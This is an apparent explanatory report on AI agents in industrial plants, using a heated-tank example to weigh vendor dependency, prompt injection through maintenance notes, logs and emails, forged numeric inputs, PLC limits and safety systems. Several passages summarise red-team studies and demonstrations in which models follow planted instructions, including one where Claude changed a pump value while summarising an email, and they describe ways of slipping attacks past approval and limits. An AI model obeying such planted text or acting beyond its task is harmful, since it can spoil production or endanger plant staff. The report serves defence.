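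The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access past the deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor is now called Grok Build. A factory whose agent supplier was in Cursor's position would have spent three months not knowing whether it needed a replacement, and would have had no say in the outcome because the contract was between two other companies.

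### When losing the agent does harm

Losing a setpoint optimiser is often harmless because the optimiser only saves money. Holding the tank at 74 °C instead of 80 °C saves 3.5 percent of the heater's full power. If the heater is rated at 10 kilowatts, staying at 80 °C for 19 days wastes at most 160 kilowatt-hours. Nothing spoils, provided the PLC returns to 80 °C when the agent stops communicating.

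The loss is more serious if the factory has come to rely on the agent. Suppose the factory adds a second, identical tank to an electrical supply that can carry only 15 kilowatts, because the agent never warms both tanks at once. The agent fails overnight with both tanks at 74 °C, and the PLCs restore the 80 °C setpoint on both at the same moment. Both heaters run at full power, the 20-kilowatt load trips the breaker, and after about 48 minutes without heat both batches fall below 70 °C. The fallback setpoint was safe for each tank alone, but nobody had tested it on both together.

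Agents that move equipment directly can also be harder to replace. If the AI at Yokkaichi stopped today, operators would have to go back to adjusting the column's two valves by hand, and those who joined after 2022 may have had little practice.

CISA warns about lost manual skill but gives no measurements, so it is uncertain how fast skills fade in plants with AI. It adds that staff may also misread the AI's output. It recommends keeping written procedures for running without AI and training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. The factory could also switch the agent off for one day a month and let the operators run the tank. For a single tank, this would use at most 8.4 extra kilowatt-hours each time, which seems a small amount for a test of both the staff and the fallback.

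### A command path that nobody documents

Many agents involve an AI platform, a cloud host and the automation vendor whose equipment the agent reaches. Help Net Security reports from the SANS Institute's 2026 survey that no single party documents whether the combined system can send commands to the controls. In about a quarter of the AI deployments surveyed, respondents were unsure whether it could. The SANS Institute (2026) presented the results with OPSWAT, which has an interest in the problem, but the lack of documentation is a plausible explanation for this uncertainty.

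In the tank example, the AI platform's manual might state that an agent can use any tool its account can reach. The cloud host's manual might describe how to connect to a customer's site, and the automation vendor's manual might state that service accounts can change settings. Even if all three are correct, an installer who gives the agent a service account lets it set the tank to 94 °C, although the factory believes it bought a system that only advises.

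Contracts can make somebody responsible for the whole path. Several of these terms follow CISA's advice, and the others follow from the cases above:

- One named company draws the complete path from the model to the PLC, tests on a spare controller whether it can carry a command, and repeats the test after any change.
- Every supplier provides an SBOM with each release, states where its models run, and reports a compromised component within a day.
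- The cloud contract states who handles access control, incident response and audits for the AI.
- The vendor connects remotely only when the operator opens the connection, and the agent's actions appear in the logs under its own identity.
- The agent's supplier guarantees a notice period longer than the factory's testing time, even if another company buys the supplier or the model provider ends its contract.
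- The operator can switch AI features off, and the process keeps running without the vendor's cloud.
- The supplier may not train models on the plant's data without permission.

A small factory is unlikely to get a large cloud company to change its standard terms. It has more influence over the agent's supplier, which can accept responsibility for the companies it chose to rely on. Compensation does not help people who lose heating in winter, so a heating plant needs a working fallback more than a penalty clause.

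### On-site and hosted models

Running the model on site removes some dependencies and leaves the factory to look after the rest.

| Count | Model on site | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the model | The factory can check a hash, but not whether the supplier's own computers were clean | The factory has to trust the provider |
| Poisoned libraries | Can reach the agent's computer through updates | Can reach the provider, and also the factory's own agent software |
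| Lost link or cloud outage | No effect if the product works offline | No new setpoints |
| Withdrawn service | The installed model keeps working, unless its licence needs an online check | The model stops on the provider's date, or at once |
| Responsibility | Fewer companies, but the factory does the maintenance | More companies, with duties spread among them |
| Plant data | Can stay in the plant | Leaves the plant |

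An "on site" label does not guarantee that a product works offline. CISA notes that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function, and tells buyers to ask whether a product can work without one. With a hosted model, the provider's staff can fix flaws the day they learn of them, and nobody has to carry model files into the plant on a USB drive. But the factory must protect its access key for the service. If malware steals the key, as the October version of LiteLLM tried to do, the provider may block the account, which would stop the agent.

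An on-site model looks better for the tank's small optimiser because it needs little computing power and the factory can keep it for years. Large language models are harder to run on site, and the strongest are often available only as hosted services. A factory that wants to use a large model can have it advise engineers, who can do without it for 19 days, and leave the setpoint to the small model.

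## The added-risk view: plant data that can steer the agent

Another reason to keep large language models away from the setpoint is that they can take instructions from the text they read, including text from people with no authority over the plant. A numeric optimiser reads no text, but false numbers can change its output. Either way, an attacker can change what the agent does without tampering with its model or libraries, so every file on its computer will still match its hash.

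### Why a patch does not remove prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. In the indirect form, which matters most for a plant, the attacker does not need to contact the agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker puts instructions in the source, which has no authority to direct the agent, and waits for the agent to read them.

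An older flaw called SQL injection looks similar. SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose technicians can search the maintenance records by typing a tank's name, and the software pastes whatever they type into an SQL command. Somebody can then type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. Programmers fix this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name separately so that the database never runs the name as a command.

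A language model does not separate instructions from data. Software cuts the factory's instructions, the operator's question and the maintenance notes into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them into one sequence. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes this lack of separation in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

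Developers can mark which parts of the input are data and train models to prioritise the real instructions. Both measures make a model less likely to follow planted text, but neither firmly separates data from instructions. Filters that block known phrases are weaker, because an attacker can reword the instruction. Models may also misjudge who wrote a text. According to the security vendor Aviatrix, a February 2026 study by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models often infer a text's source from its style. If so, a model could treat a contractor's note written like a shift manager's order as a real order.

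This makes prompt injection different from the flaw in the Hitachi units in Poland, which a later firmware version fixed. A newer language model may follow planted instructions less often, but the factory's operators can't assume it never will.

### Who can write what the agent reads

*From Detection to Action* (2026) reports that language models can already support plant operators by searching documentation, calling tools and generating control code, but that the actions they propose rarely come with explicit checks against interlocks and operating limits. To do this work, an agent has to read text written by many people.

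| Text | Who normally writes it | Who else may be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm messages | Engineers who set up the SCADA system | Anyone with access to the SCADA server; a device that supplies part of the message |
| Tag names (the labels of readings and commands) | Control engineers and installers | Anyone who can edit a project file |
| Maintenance notes | Technicians and contractors | Anyone who can use one of their accounts |
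| Manuals and bulletins | Equipment makers | Whoever controls the website or shared folder they come from |
| Emails | Anyone | Anyone who knows the address |

Most of these people cannot change a setpoint. Plants have rarely controlled maintenance notes as tightly as PLC programs, because a note had no effect until a person read it and acted on it. CISA lists prompt injection among the risks that AI brings to OT. It expects language models to work mostly on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the plant. But that data can include all the texts in the table.

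Automatic messages can carry planted instructions, as emails can, because software often copies outside text into them. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid instructions in cloud logs, the records that online services keep of their own activity. Eight language models that could run repair commands then read the logs to diagnose faults. They ran the planted command word for word in between 0 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2 percent (Llama 3.3 70B) of trials. When told not to carry out fixes, most of the models never ran it, but Llama still did in 30 percent of trials. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which tested AI assistants for security staff, concluded that they should treat raw logs as hostile input. Plant alarms are usually shorter and more standardised than cloud logs, so they probably leave an attacker less room for planted instructions.

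An agent with a camera also reads whatever text is in view. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that text placed in a robot's surroundings can take over its decisions. In a plant, text on a sticker beside a gauge could do the same to an agent that reads the gauge by camera.

### A planted note at the tank

Suppose the factory lets a language-model agent choose the tank's setpoint every evening. The agent reads the temperature, the production schedule and the week's maintenance notes, and it has write access through its own account. Contractors file these notes through a web form, and one contractor wants to spoil a batch.

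1. The contractor files an ordinary-looking note that also contains a false claim about the temperature the liquid needs.
2. That evening, the agent collects the week's notes, as the factory set it up to do.
3. The model treats the false claim as a change to its task and proposes 66 °C.
4. The agent's software sends 66 to the PLC under the agent's account, which has permission to change the setpoint.
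5. The PLC switches the heater off. The tank cools from 80 °C at about 5 degrees an hour and falls below 70 °C after two hours. The safety system, which guards against overheating, does not react.

Nobody stole a password or exploited a flaw in the PLC. Signed setpoints would not have helped, because the agent's signature was valid. Unless the PLC enforces its own lower limit, only a person who happens to look at the screen can save the batch. An investigator would see that the agent sent 66, but would have to work out which of the many texts it read that evening caused it.

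Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested how easily language models accept such text. They had five models produce six kinds of industrial document, including work orders based on sensor logs and technicians' notes. The researchers either hid a hostile instruction in the source document, as in the tank example, or added it to the end of the prompt. Across 3,000 trials, 65.1 percent of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 57 percent for instructions hidden in the document and 73.2 percent for those added to the prompt.

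How often the hostile instructions succeeded depended on the type of instruction and the model. In the work-order task, instructions to replace true information with false succeeded in 97 percent of trials, while instructions to leave something out succeeded in 27 percent. Three small open models followed between 84 and 90 percent of all the hostile instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o followed 55.8 percent, and a Claude Sonnet model (the paper gives its version as both 4.6 and 5) followed 10.7 percent. The Claude model still accepted false information in 45 percent of trials.

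These rates may not apply to a real plant. The models themselves wrote the test documents, the researchers corrected them by hand, and a program counted successes by searching the output for telltale text. The small open models push up the average, and a supplier would probably not choose them.

The 45 percent is still the most worrying figure for the tank. Watson and colleagues suggest that false corrections work well because they look like normal use, and an agent would expect to find corrections in a maintenance note. A true note that a new liquid spoils below 75 °C would look much like a false one. Watson and colleagues recommend checking information against several sources. The factory could take the limit from a recipe database that only its process engineers can edit, and let the agent use maintenance notes only as background.

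### Demonstrations on physical and simulated equipment

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that attackers can operate physical devices by planting text that an AI assistant reads. The researchers put instructions in emails and calendar invitations to people who used Google's Gemini assistant. When a user later asked Gemini about their messages or appointments, it also read the planted instruction, and the attack could then open the windows or switch on the boiler in the user's home. The paper demonstrated 14 attacks, all on the researchers' own accounts. Some used Gemini to delete appointments or start a video call that showed the user.

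Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded with extra confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that detects planted instructions. The researchers had rated 73 percent of the threats as high or critical, and estimated that countermeasures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google described the techniques as theoretical, although the researchers had recorded videos of all 14.

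*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (2025), by the pseudonymous veganmosfet, describes a smaller demonstration with industrial software. Veganmosfet asked Anthropic's Claude to summarise an email while Claude had access to WinCC Unified, Siemens' SCADA software. Claude wrote the summary and also issued a command to change the value that controls a pump. According to veganmosfet, the connector between Claude and the SCADA software had no bug. This was one person's test, and no plant shut down, despite the title.

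*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of five language-model agents in a simulated nuclear control room. The agents took the roles of a real crew, including a senior operator with final authority and an independent safety adviser. Attackers posed as outsiders, plant managers, maintenance staff or vendors sending advisories, and in some sessions they controlled a helper AI that the crew consulted. Each attack could run to ten messages. Fixed rules decided which actions needed approval, and a simple program stood in for the human approver.

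Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 attack sessions against four leading models. Depending on the model, 13 to 18 sessions (8.7 to 12.1 percent) ended with the loss of a safety function, which marks the plant as unsafe in the simulator. An attacker who could try ten sessions, each with an independent one in ten chance of success, would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time. The simulator was abstract and text-based, so these figures don't predict how a real reactor would fare.

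The models failed in different sessions. At least one model failed in about a third of the sessions, but all four never failed in the same one. The same guardrails or safety adviser that helped one model could make another easier to attack. A factory that has to replace its hosted model every 14 months would therefore have to retest its defences each time.

Nobody has publicly documented a prompt injection that changed the physical process in a working plant. This is weak evidence of safety, because few plants, if any, give a language model write access. Operators could also mistake such an attack for a model error, since the plant's records would show a valid command from a valid account.

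### False numbers and learned optimisers

A planted note cannot affect the tank's small optimiser, and the plant was already exposed to forged temperatures before the agent arrived. The agent adds exposure through numbers the plant did not previously use, such as the electricity price.

Suppose the optimiser has learned to lower the setpoint as electricity gets more expensive:

setpoint = 80 − 0.02 × price in euros per megawatt-hour

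At €300, the highest price in its training data, it proposes 74 °C. If an attacker changes the price feed to €700, it proposes 66 °C and the batch spoils. The attacker does this without touching any equipment in the plant, and may only need access to a price service on the internet. A neural network's formula is much longer, and its output for a price it has never seen is harder to predict. Rejecting any price outside the training range would stop this attack, but it would also stop the agent from using the price during a real shortage.

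An attacker may also be able to move the output with readings that all look normal. Suppose a larger optimiser reads 40 temperatures from around the site, and raising any one of them by a degree moves its proposed setpoint by a quarter of a degree, up for some sensors and down for others. If every sensor has a random error of about half a degree, the effects mostly cancel and the proposal shifts by about 0.8 degrees. If an attacker chooses the direction of all 40 errors, the effects add up to 40 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5 degrees. A proposal of 74 becomes 69, although no reading is off by more than half a degree. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. This attack is difficult because the attacker has to know the model well and control all 40 readings.

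False numbers can also get into the model through training. If the supplier retrains the optimiser on the plant's records to correct drift, false readings from the spring can still affect its setpoints in the summer, after the intruder has gone. The new model file would have a valid signature because the supplier made it.

*SiLR* (2026) tested false readings on an AI controller that was a language model rather than a numeric optimiser. The agent proposed control actions, and a separate check could reject them. The attacks included a fake operator's order to use an aggressive setpoint, false observations, and two versions of an attack meant to stall the agent. Each ran five times in each of three scenarios, and none of the 60 runs succeeded. Another 15 runs without an attack also caused no harm.

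With 60 runs, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 6 percent, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. For the 15 runs with false observations, the upper end is about 20 percent. The check also rejected far more proposals when the agent read the fake order, which suggests that the planted text did influence the model and that the low success rate was mostly due to the check. The result gives little indication of how far false readings would move a numeric optimiser, which a factory would have to measure on its own agent, for example by feeding it false values in a simulator.

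### How permission turns a mistake into damage

The harm a misled agent can do depends on what its account is allowed to do. If the agent can only propose a value of 66, an operator could reject it, but if the agent has write access, the planted note spoils a batch. If the installer gave the agent the engineers' account to save time, the same kind of note could lead it to change the PID gains or run the neighboring acid pump.

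Security specialists call an agent in this position a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into misusing its greater rights. David C considers language models inherently confusable. He suggests planning for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing.

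Under this rule, an agent that reads contractors' notes can do only what a contractor can do, so it cannot change the tank's setpoint. The factory would therefore have to split the agent. A language model could read the notes and write summaries for the engineers, while the small optimiser sets the temperature from numbers alone. Anything the language model passes to the optimiser should be a number that somebody has checked, because free text could carry the planted instruction.

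Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the main government guidance on these permissions. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May as joint work with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It deals mainly with language-model agents in office IT, although its authors also have critical infrastructure in mind and refer plants to CISA's earlier OT guidance. The agencies advise using such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Their advice on permissions falls under three headings:

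- **Privilege.** Each agent gets the minimum access its task needs, and the system checks its permission at every request. A check made only at start-up can leave an agent with rights that somebody has since withdrawn. The people who design or run the system decide which actions need human approval, and the agent has no say in it.
- **Identity.** Each agent has its own identity and keys, and high-impact actions require credentials that expire quickly. The system refuses any agent that is missing from a register of approved ones.
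- **Accountability.** The organisation names who owns the risk and who is legally responsible. Logs record what the agent read, which tools it used and what it decided, and the agent cannot alter them.

The accountability advice needs care in a plant because a language model's answers vary. An investigator who gives the agent the same notes the next morning may get a setpoint of 74 instead of 66. The log therefore has to contain both the text the agent read that evening and the setpoint it sent.

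Identity controls would not have stopped the planted note, because the agent's identity was genuine. The agencies warn that a tricked agent produces audit logs that look legitimate, which delays detection. Their advice on privileges would have helped more. They suggest judging actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility. Spoiling a batch is irreversible, so someone applying this strictly would require approval for any setpoint that could spoil one, and would keep a language model away from a city's heating altogether.

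In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organisations should be able to interrupt or halt an agent while it works. At the tank, the halt also has to trigger the 80 °C fallback. Neither document measures how many attacks its advice would prevent. Lee and colleagues' AI crews lost safety functions even though high-impact actions needed approval, which suggests that approval alone is not enough.

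### The comparison with human operators

Someone who holds the inheritance view can reply that false data also misleads human operators, as Stuxnet's recorded readings were meant to do at Natanz. Forkast describes a US advisory from April 2026 about Iranian-affiliated attackers who targeted water utilities in 12 states, changed SCADA displays and disabled alarm logic. According to Daily Security Review's *TwoNet Hacktivists Breach Decoy Water Treatment Plant*, the security firm Forescout watched an intruder at a decoy plant change setpoints, disable alarms and remove the PLCs from the operator screen's data sources, so the screen no longer showed live values.

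The reply is largely right about forged readings. An operator can check the tank in person only when on site, while an agent can compare temperature with heater power all night.

The reply is weaker for planted text. An operator may well believe a false note, but will probably think it odd to find an order in an alarm message or a tag name. An operator who knows that the liquid spoils below 70 °C will probably call someone before entering 66 °C. An agent may also read every note, manual and email that mentions the tank, including many that no operator would open, so the attacker has more places to put the text.

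If a supplier runs the same model at fifty factories, a note that works at one may well work at the others, whereas fifty human crews would react differently from one another. Lee and colleagues' four models failed in different ways, which suggests that a mix of models would give some of the same protection. But their study tested only AI crews, so it can't show whether people would have lost fewer than 13 of the 149 sessions.

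## The containment view: limits set outside the AI

Using a mix of models might stop fifty factories from failing in the same way, but some of the models would still fail. People who hold the containment view assume that the tank's agent will sometimes be wrong and that an attacker may one day control it, so they want safety to depend on equipment that works the same way whatever the agent does.

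The main argument for this view is that a limit works regardless of what caused a bad setpoint. In earlier examples, the agent proposed 66 °C because of a planted note or a forged electricity price, and 69 °C because of a tampered or badly trained model. An operator could also type 94 instead of 74. If the PLC requires a person's approval for any setpoint outside 70 to 80 °C, it holds back all of these, and the engineer who programs the rule does not have to understand the model. But this only works if the limits are correct and neither the agent nor anyone who takes it over can change them.

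### What nine agencies advise

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 is the fullest official version of this view. The agencies prefer a push-based design, in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no standing connection into the plant. The twelve-zone site's broker, which sits in a buffer zone, fits this pattern. If the tank had a similar broker, an intruder on the agent's computer would have no open route to the historian.

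This suits an agent that only reports or advises, such as the read-only maintenance system in CISA's example. CISA gives less detail on how a setpoint should get back to the plant. The factory could apply the same principle by having a small program inside the plant fetch one number from the buffer zone every five minutes and pass it to the PLC. The plant would then open every connection itself, and an intruder outside could only leave a bad number in the buffer.

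The agencies also advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI can be too slow for some processes. Help Net Security reports that in the SANS Institute's survey on AI threats, 26 percent of working AI deployments could already write data or commands to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. The figure does not show how many of these deployments need an operator's approval first.

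CISA asks plants to decide in advance when the ordinary controls should take over from a poorly performing AI. For example, the tank's PLC could go back to 80 °C if the liquid stays more than 2 degrees from the agent's forecast for half an hour. This rule would be better at catching drift than at catching an attack, because an intruder on the agent's computer could change the forecast too.

CISA also wants the logs to identify the AI separately from people and other machines, so that an investigator can tell which of them sent a setpoint of 88 °C.

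The agencies' firmest judgement is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. Not every setpoint is a safety decision. Choosing 74 °C for the tank is mainly a decision about energy, while cutting the heater's power at 95 °C is a safety decision. At a gas plant that handles hydrogen sulphide, many ordinary setpoints affect safety, so the operator has to decide which ones count as safety decisions.

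All of this advice is voluntary, and the agencies give no measurements of how much risk it removes. They also ask owners to consider whether an established technology would work instead of AI. The NSA (2025), the US signals-intelligence agency and one of the nine, summarises this as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The tank's owner might find that using a timer to lower the setpoint to 74 °C every night saves nearly as much as the agent does.

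### Checks between the agent and the heater

Control systems often check the numbers that operators type, and Michael Hoffman thinks AI-generated setpoints need the same checks. Hoffman wrote the survey report and presented SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026). According to Help Net Security, he recommends rejecting values outside the equipment's limits, capping how fast values can change, flagging anything outside the normal range, and having a person approve changes that affect safety.

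At the tank, an engineer could program the PLC to treat every new setpoint as follows:

1. If it is below 60 °C or above 90 °C, reject it and keep the current setpoint.
2. If it is within those limits but outside the normal range of 70 to 80 °C, hold it until an operator approves it.
3. Once it is accepted, move the setpoint towards it by no more than 0.5 °C a minute.

| Current setpoint | Proposal | What the PLC does |
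|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 95 °C | Rejects it |
| 80 °C | 88 °C | Waits for approval, then takes 16 minutes to get there |
| 72 °C | 79 °C | Accepts it and takes 14 minutes |
| 80 °C | 66 °C | Waits for approval |
| 74 °C | 70 °C | Accepts it and takes 8 minutes |

The upper limit is 90 °C, and the safety system trips at 95 °C. The gap lets the liquid overshoot its setpoint slightly without stopping production.

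The rate cap does little to protect this tank, because the liquid warms by only about 10 °C an hour at full power. The liquid takes about 42 minutes to go from 72 °C to 79 °C, three times as long as the setpoint does. The cap still gives operators time to notice that the setpoint is moving. The cap matters more for pressures and flows, which can change dangerously within seconds.

The PLC should enforce the limits on the final value, whoever sent it. An intruder on the agent's computer could delete limits that ran there, and could bypass limits on the SCADA server by writing to the PLC directly. The agent's account must also have no permission to edit the limits. Engineers can still change them from the engineering workstation, so an intruder on that workstation can too.

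### Harm within the limits

In the last row of the table, the PLC accepts a setpoint of 70 °C without anyone's approval. This leaves no margin, because the batch spoils below 70 °C. Raising the bottom of the normal range to 72 °C would fix this without affecting the agent's usual setpoint of 74 °C.

It is harder to stop a sequence of setpoints that does damage even though each one is acceptable. Suppose an attacker who controls the agent's computer sends 70 °C, waits 20 minutes for the setpoint to get there, sends 80 °C, and keeps alternating all day. The PLC accepts every value because each is within the normal range and the setpoint never moves faster than 0.5 °C a minute.

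The liquid's temperature changes too slowly to follow the setpoint and stays close to 75 °C, so the batch is unharmed and the temperature on the operators' screen looks steady. When the setpoint is 5 degrees above the liquid's temperature, the proportional term adds 50 percent to the roughly 32 percent power needed to hold the tank at 75 °C. When it is 5 degrees below, the heater switches off. The heater therefore swings between off and about 80 percent power 36 times a day, and its parts wear because they expand and contract each time. With one setback a night, the agent would take a year to cause as many swings as the attacker causes in about ten days.

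A daily limit on the setpoint's total movement would stop this attack. On a normal day the setpoint moves 12 degrees, from 80 down to 74 and back. The attack moves it 720 degrees a day, so it would reach a 40-degree limit after 80 minutes. But the engineer has to think of this pattern before adding the limit, and a different pattern might stay within it.

CISA expects that as operators gain experience, software thresholds can shift from setpoints towards anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour in general. Anomaly detection might catch patterns that nobody has listed, but it also raises false alarms, and CISA advises comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events. If a detector checks the tank every hour and wrongly raises an alarm 1 percent of the time, it produces about 88 false alarms a year. If one real attack happens that year, only about one alarm in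 89 is genuine, and operators who have to investigate each one will soon stop taking them seriously.

The factory could instead have each alarm return the tank to 80 °C for an hour without involving anyone. With a 10-kilowatt heater, responding to 88 false alarms a year would use at most 31 kilowatt-hours. This works because 80 °C is a safe fallback for a single tank, but it would not be safe for the two tanks that share a 15-kilowatt supply.

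The rules also check the setpoint, not the liquid's temperature, so they would not catch the forged thermometer reading that left the tank at 68 °C. To catch it, the PLC would need a second thermometer on its own wire and a rule that raises an alarm when the two readings differ by more than, for example, 2 °C.

Limits, like models, can go out of date. When the factory switches to a liquid that spoils below 75 °C, somebody has to change the normal range. With a 2-degree margin, the new range is 77 to 80 °C, and the agent's maximum saving halves, from 3.5 to 1.75 percent of the heater's full power. The factory would then have a reason to loosen the limit again, much like Google's engineers, who narrowed their AI's operating range and later hoped to widen it.

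### An independent safety system

The checks in the PLC still depend on the PLC itself, so plants where failure could hurt people add a safety system. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the American industrial security company Dragos, describes how such equipment works. A safety controller is usually a kind of PLC, built to stricter standards. Some models have three processors that run the same program and vote on the result. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. If all the processors fail or the power goes off, the controller's outputs can drop to a safe state, which for the tank means the heater is off.

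AI does not fit easily into this design because a neural network's error rate is much harder to estimate than the failure rate of a relay or a processor. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that current technical standards for AI are mostly about office IT.

A safety system's value depends on its independence from the controls. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance each year that the controls drive the tank past 95 °C, and the safety system fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. The chance that both fail in a given year is 1 in 20,000. Now suppose an intruder causes one in ten of those overheatings and switches off the safety system from the same computer. The chance of an overheating that nothing stops rises a hundredfold, to about 1 in 200. The safety equipment is as reliable as before, but the two failures now have a common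 cause.

The safety system and the agent should not share a network or credentials. On a shared network, an intruder on the agent's computer can contact the safety controller. Separate networks are not enough if an administrator uses the same password on both, because an intruder who steals it only needs to find one machine that can connect to the safety system.

Dragos says many plants connect their safety and control systems anyway because shared wiring is cheaper and readings from the safety system are useful on the operators' screens. The SANS Institute notes that safety systems used to be more isolated, but plants increasingly share networks, workstations and instruments between safety and control.

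An AI agent gives plants another reason to connect their safety systems to other machines. The tank's agent needs an independent temperature reading to recognise a forged one, and the safety system's thermometer would be ideal. The factory can share that reading without exposing the safety system to attack by sending it through a data diode. A cheaper option is a firewall that lets other machines read from the safety controller but not write to it. Dragos notes that engineers then have to walk to the safety workstation to change the controller's program, but that they rarely need to.

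### Triton

In 2017 attackers got into the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery in Saudi Arabia, using malware that researchers call Triton or Trisis.

Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the attackers' route from public reports. They had entered the office network by May through a badly configured firewall. They stole administrators' logins and used them around 29 May to move from a historian server to an engineering workstation in the plant's control system. That gave them access to the safety system's workstation and controllers. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* notes that the refinery had in some way integrated the control and safety systems.

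On 2 June the malware accidentally shut down one safety controller, and the refinery stopped. Engineers from Schneider Electric, which made the controller, blamed a mechanical fault. The refinery restarted after a week, and the attackers kept their access for two more months. On the evening of 4 August, six safety controllers shut the refinery down again, this time for ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which seems low for ten days at a refinery.

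Nobody was hurt and no equipment broke, partly because the attackers made mistakes. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the August shutdown to bugs in the malware, which the controllers detected as an anomaly. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment in which US prosecutors allege that a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute and others designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while it appeared normal.

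In its 2017 report, Dragos argued that an intruder in a safety system does not make the plant unsafe as long as the system still fails safe. It considered a shutdown more likely than destruction because causing damage takes detailed knowledge of the process. The refinery's safety system did fail safe both times, but this supports the containment view only weakly, since better-written malware might not have triggered a shutdown.

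The accounts of the weakness also differ. Dragos wrote that the malware relied on no inherent flaw in Schneider's products, while the FBI later described a vulnerability that Schneider fixed in June 2018 and warned that plants were still using older versions. Both considered a physical key switch on the controller important. At the refinery, the switch was set to allow program changes. According to Dragos, the attackers could not have made arbitrary changes to the controller's logic if it had been set to "run".

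A key is useful because nobody can turn it over a network, and an AI agent cannot turn it at all. The FBI advises plants to show an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the key is in the "program" position. It also recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks, with engineering workstations that connect to nothing else. For the simplest dangers, a plant can go further and use protection that has no software to attack. For example, the tank's heater could have a mechanical cut-out that opens at a fixed temperature.

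The published accounts of the attack do not mention an AI agent, but the attackers went through a historian, which is where an agent usually gets its data. The misdiagnosis in June also matters for plants that rely on containment. The trip protected the refinery that day, but the engineers treated it as a fault, which gave the attackers a second chance. After August, the attackers broke into a file server to learn how the refinery had responded.

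### Human approval

The PLC's rules leave the hardest cases to a person. If the agent proposed a new setpoint every five minutes and an operator spent one minute on each, reviewing proposals for one tank would take almost five hours a day. The work becomes manageable if the operator reviews only proposals outside the normal range. For faster processes, even this may not help. The AI at Yokkaichi moves two valves continuously, so operators can only watch it and stop it. CISA warns that when AI directly controls a process, problems can escalate before anyone notices.

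Operator approval also depends on an accurate screen. Suppose an intruder makes the tank's reading show 62 °C while the liquid is at 80 °C. The agent proposes 88 °C to warm it quickly, and the operator, believing the tank is too cold, approves. Stuxnet replayed normal readings to Iranian operators, and the consultancy Booz Allen has demonstrated false operator screens in a test. An intruder on the SCADA server could also show a request for 74 °C and send 88 °C to the PLC when the operator clicks "approve". The factory can prevent that substitution by having the operator type the number on a small panel wired directly to the PLC, next to a display from the second thermometer.

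Operators' habit of approving requests is harder to design around. Suppose the agent asks for approval ten times a month and one request in 500 is harmful. An operator would then see a harmful request about once every four years, after approving hundreds of good ones. The factory could send a deliberately bad request every month and record whether the operator refuses it. This would keep operators alert and measure how well approval works.

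Help Net Security reports that plants often approve field changes and after-hours remote access off screen, by phone or radio, once someone recognises the caller's voice. One in five respondents to the SANS Institute's AI survey had encountered attempts to deceive site staff with deepfakes, and voice cloning needs less recorded speech than it used to. A supervisor who gets a call asking for approval should hang up and call back on a number already on file.

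Approval therefore seems to work best for rare, slow decisions where the operator has separate information. It is a poor substitute for the limits in the PLC, which apply in the same way however many requests come in.

### Running without the agent

When the agent fails, the first fallback is ordinary automation. The PLC can hold 80 °C without the agent, even if the SCADA server also fails. If the PLC stops too, somebody has to run the heater by hand.

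One tank is easy to control by hand. With the heater at full power, the liquid warms by about 10 °C an hour, and with the heater off, it cools by about 5 °C an hour. To keep it between 72 and 80 °C, an operator would switch the heater on for 48 minutes and off for 96. That takes 40 visits to the switch over 48 hours. A factory with thirty such tanks would need 1,200 visits, or 25 an hour.

Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports on another SANS Institute survey, of 696 practitioners. Only 15 percent said their plants could sustain safe production of critical processes by hand for more than 48 hours without central SCADA or DCS control. Another 34 percent said they were partly capable, and 40 percent did not know. Losing central control is a much worse failure than losing an AI agent, so plants that could not run by hand for two days may still manage well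 without an agent if their ordinary controls work.

Security chiefs were far more confident. All who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the whole office network, 38 percent indefinitely on isolated plant systems and 62 percent temporarily with manual controls. Their sample was smaller than the main one, and the two groups answered different questions, so the gap is suggestive at most. Only 58 percent of the leaders' exercises required frontline engineers and operators to take part, although they would be running the plant by hand.

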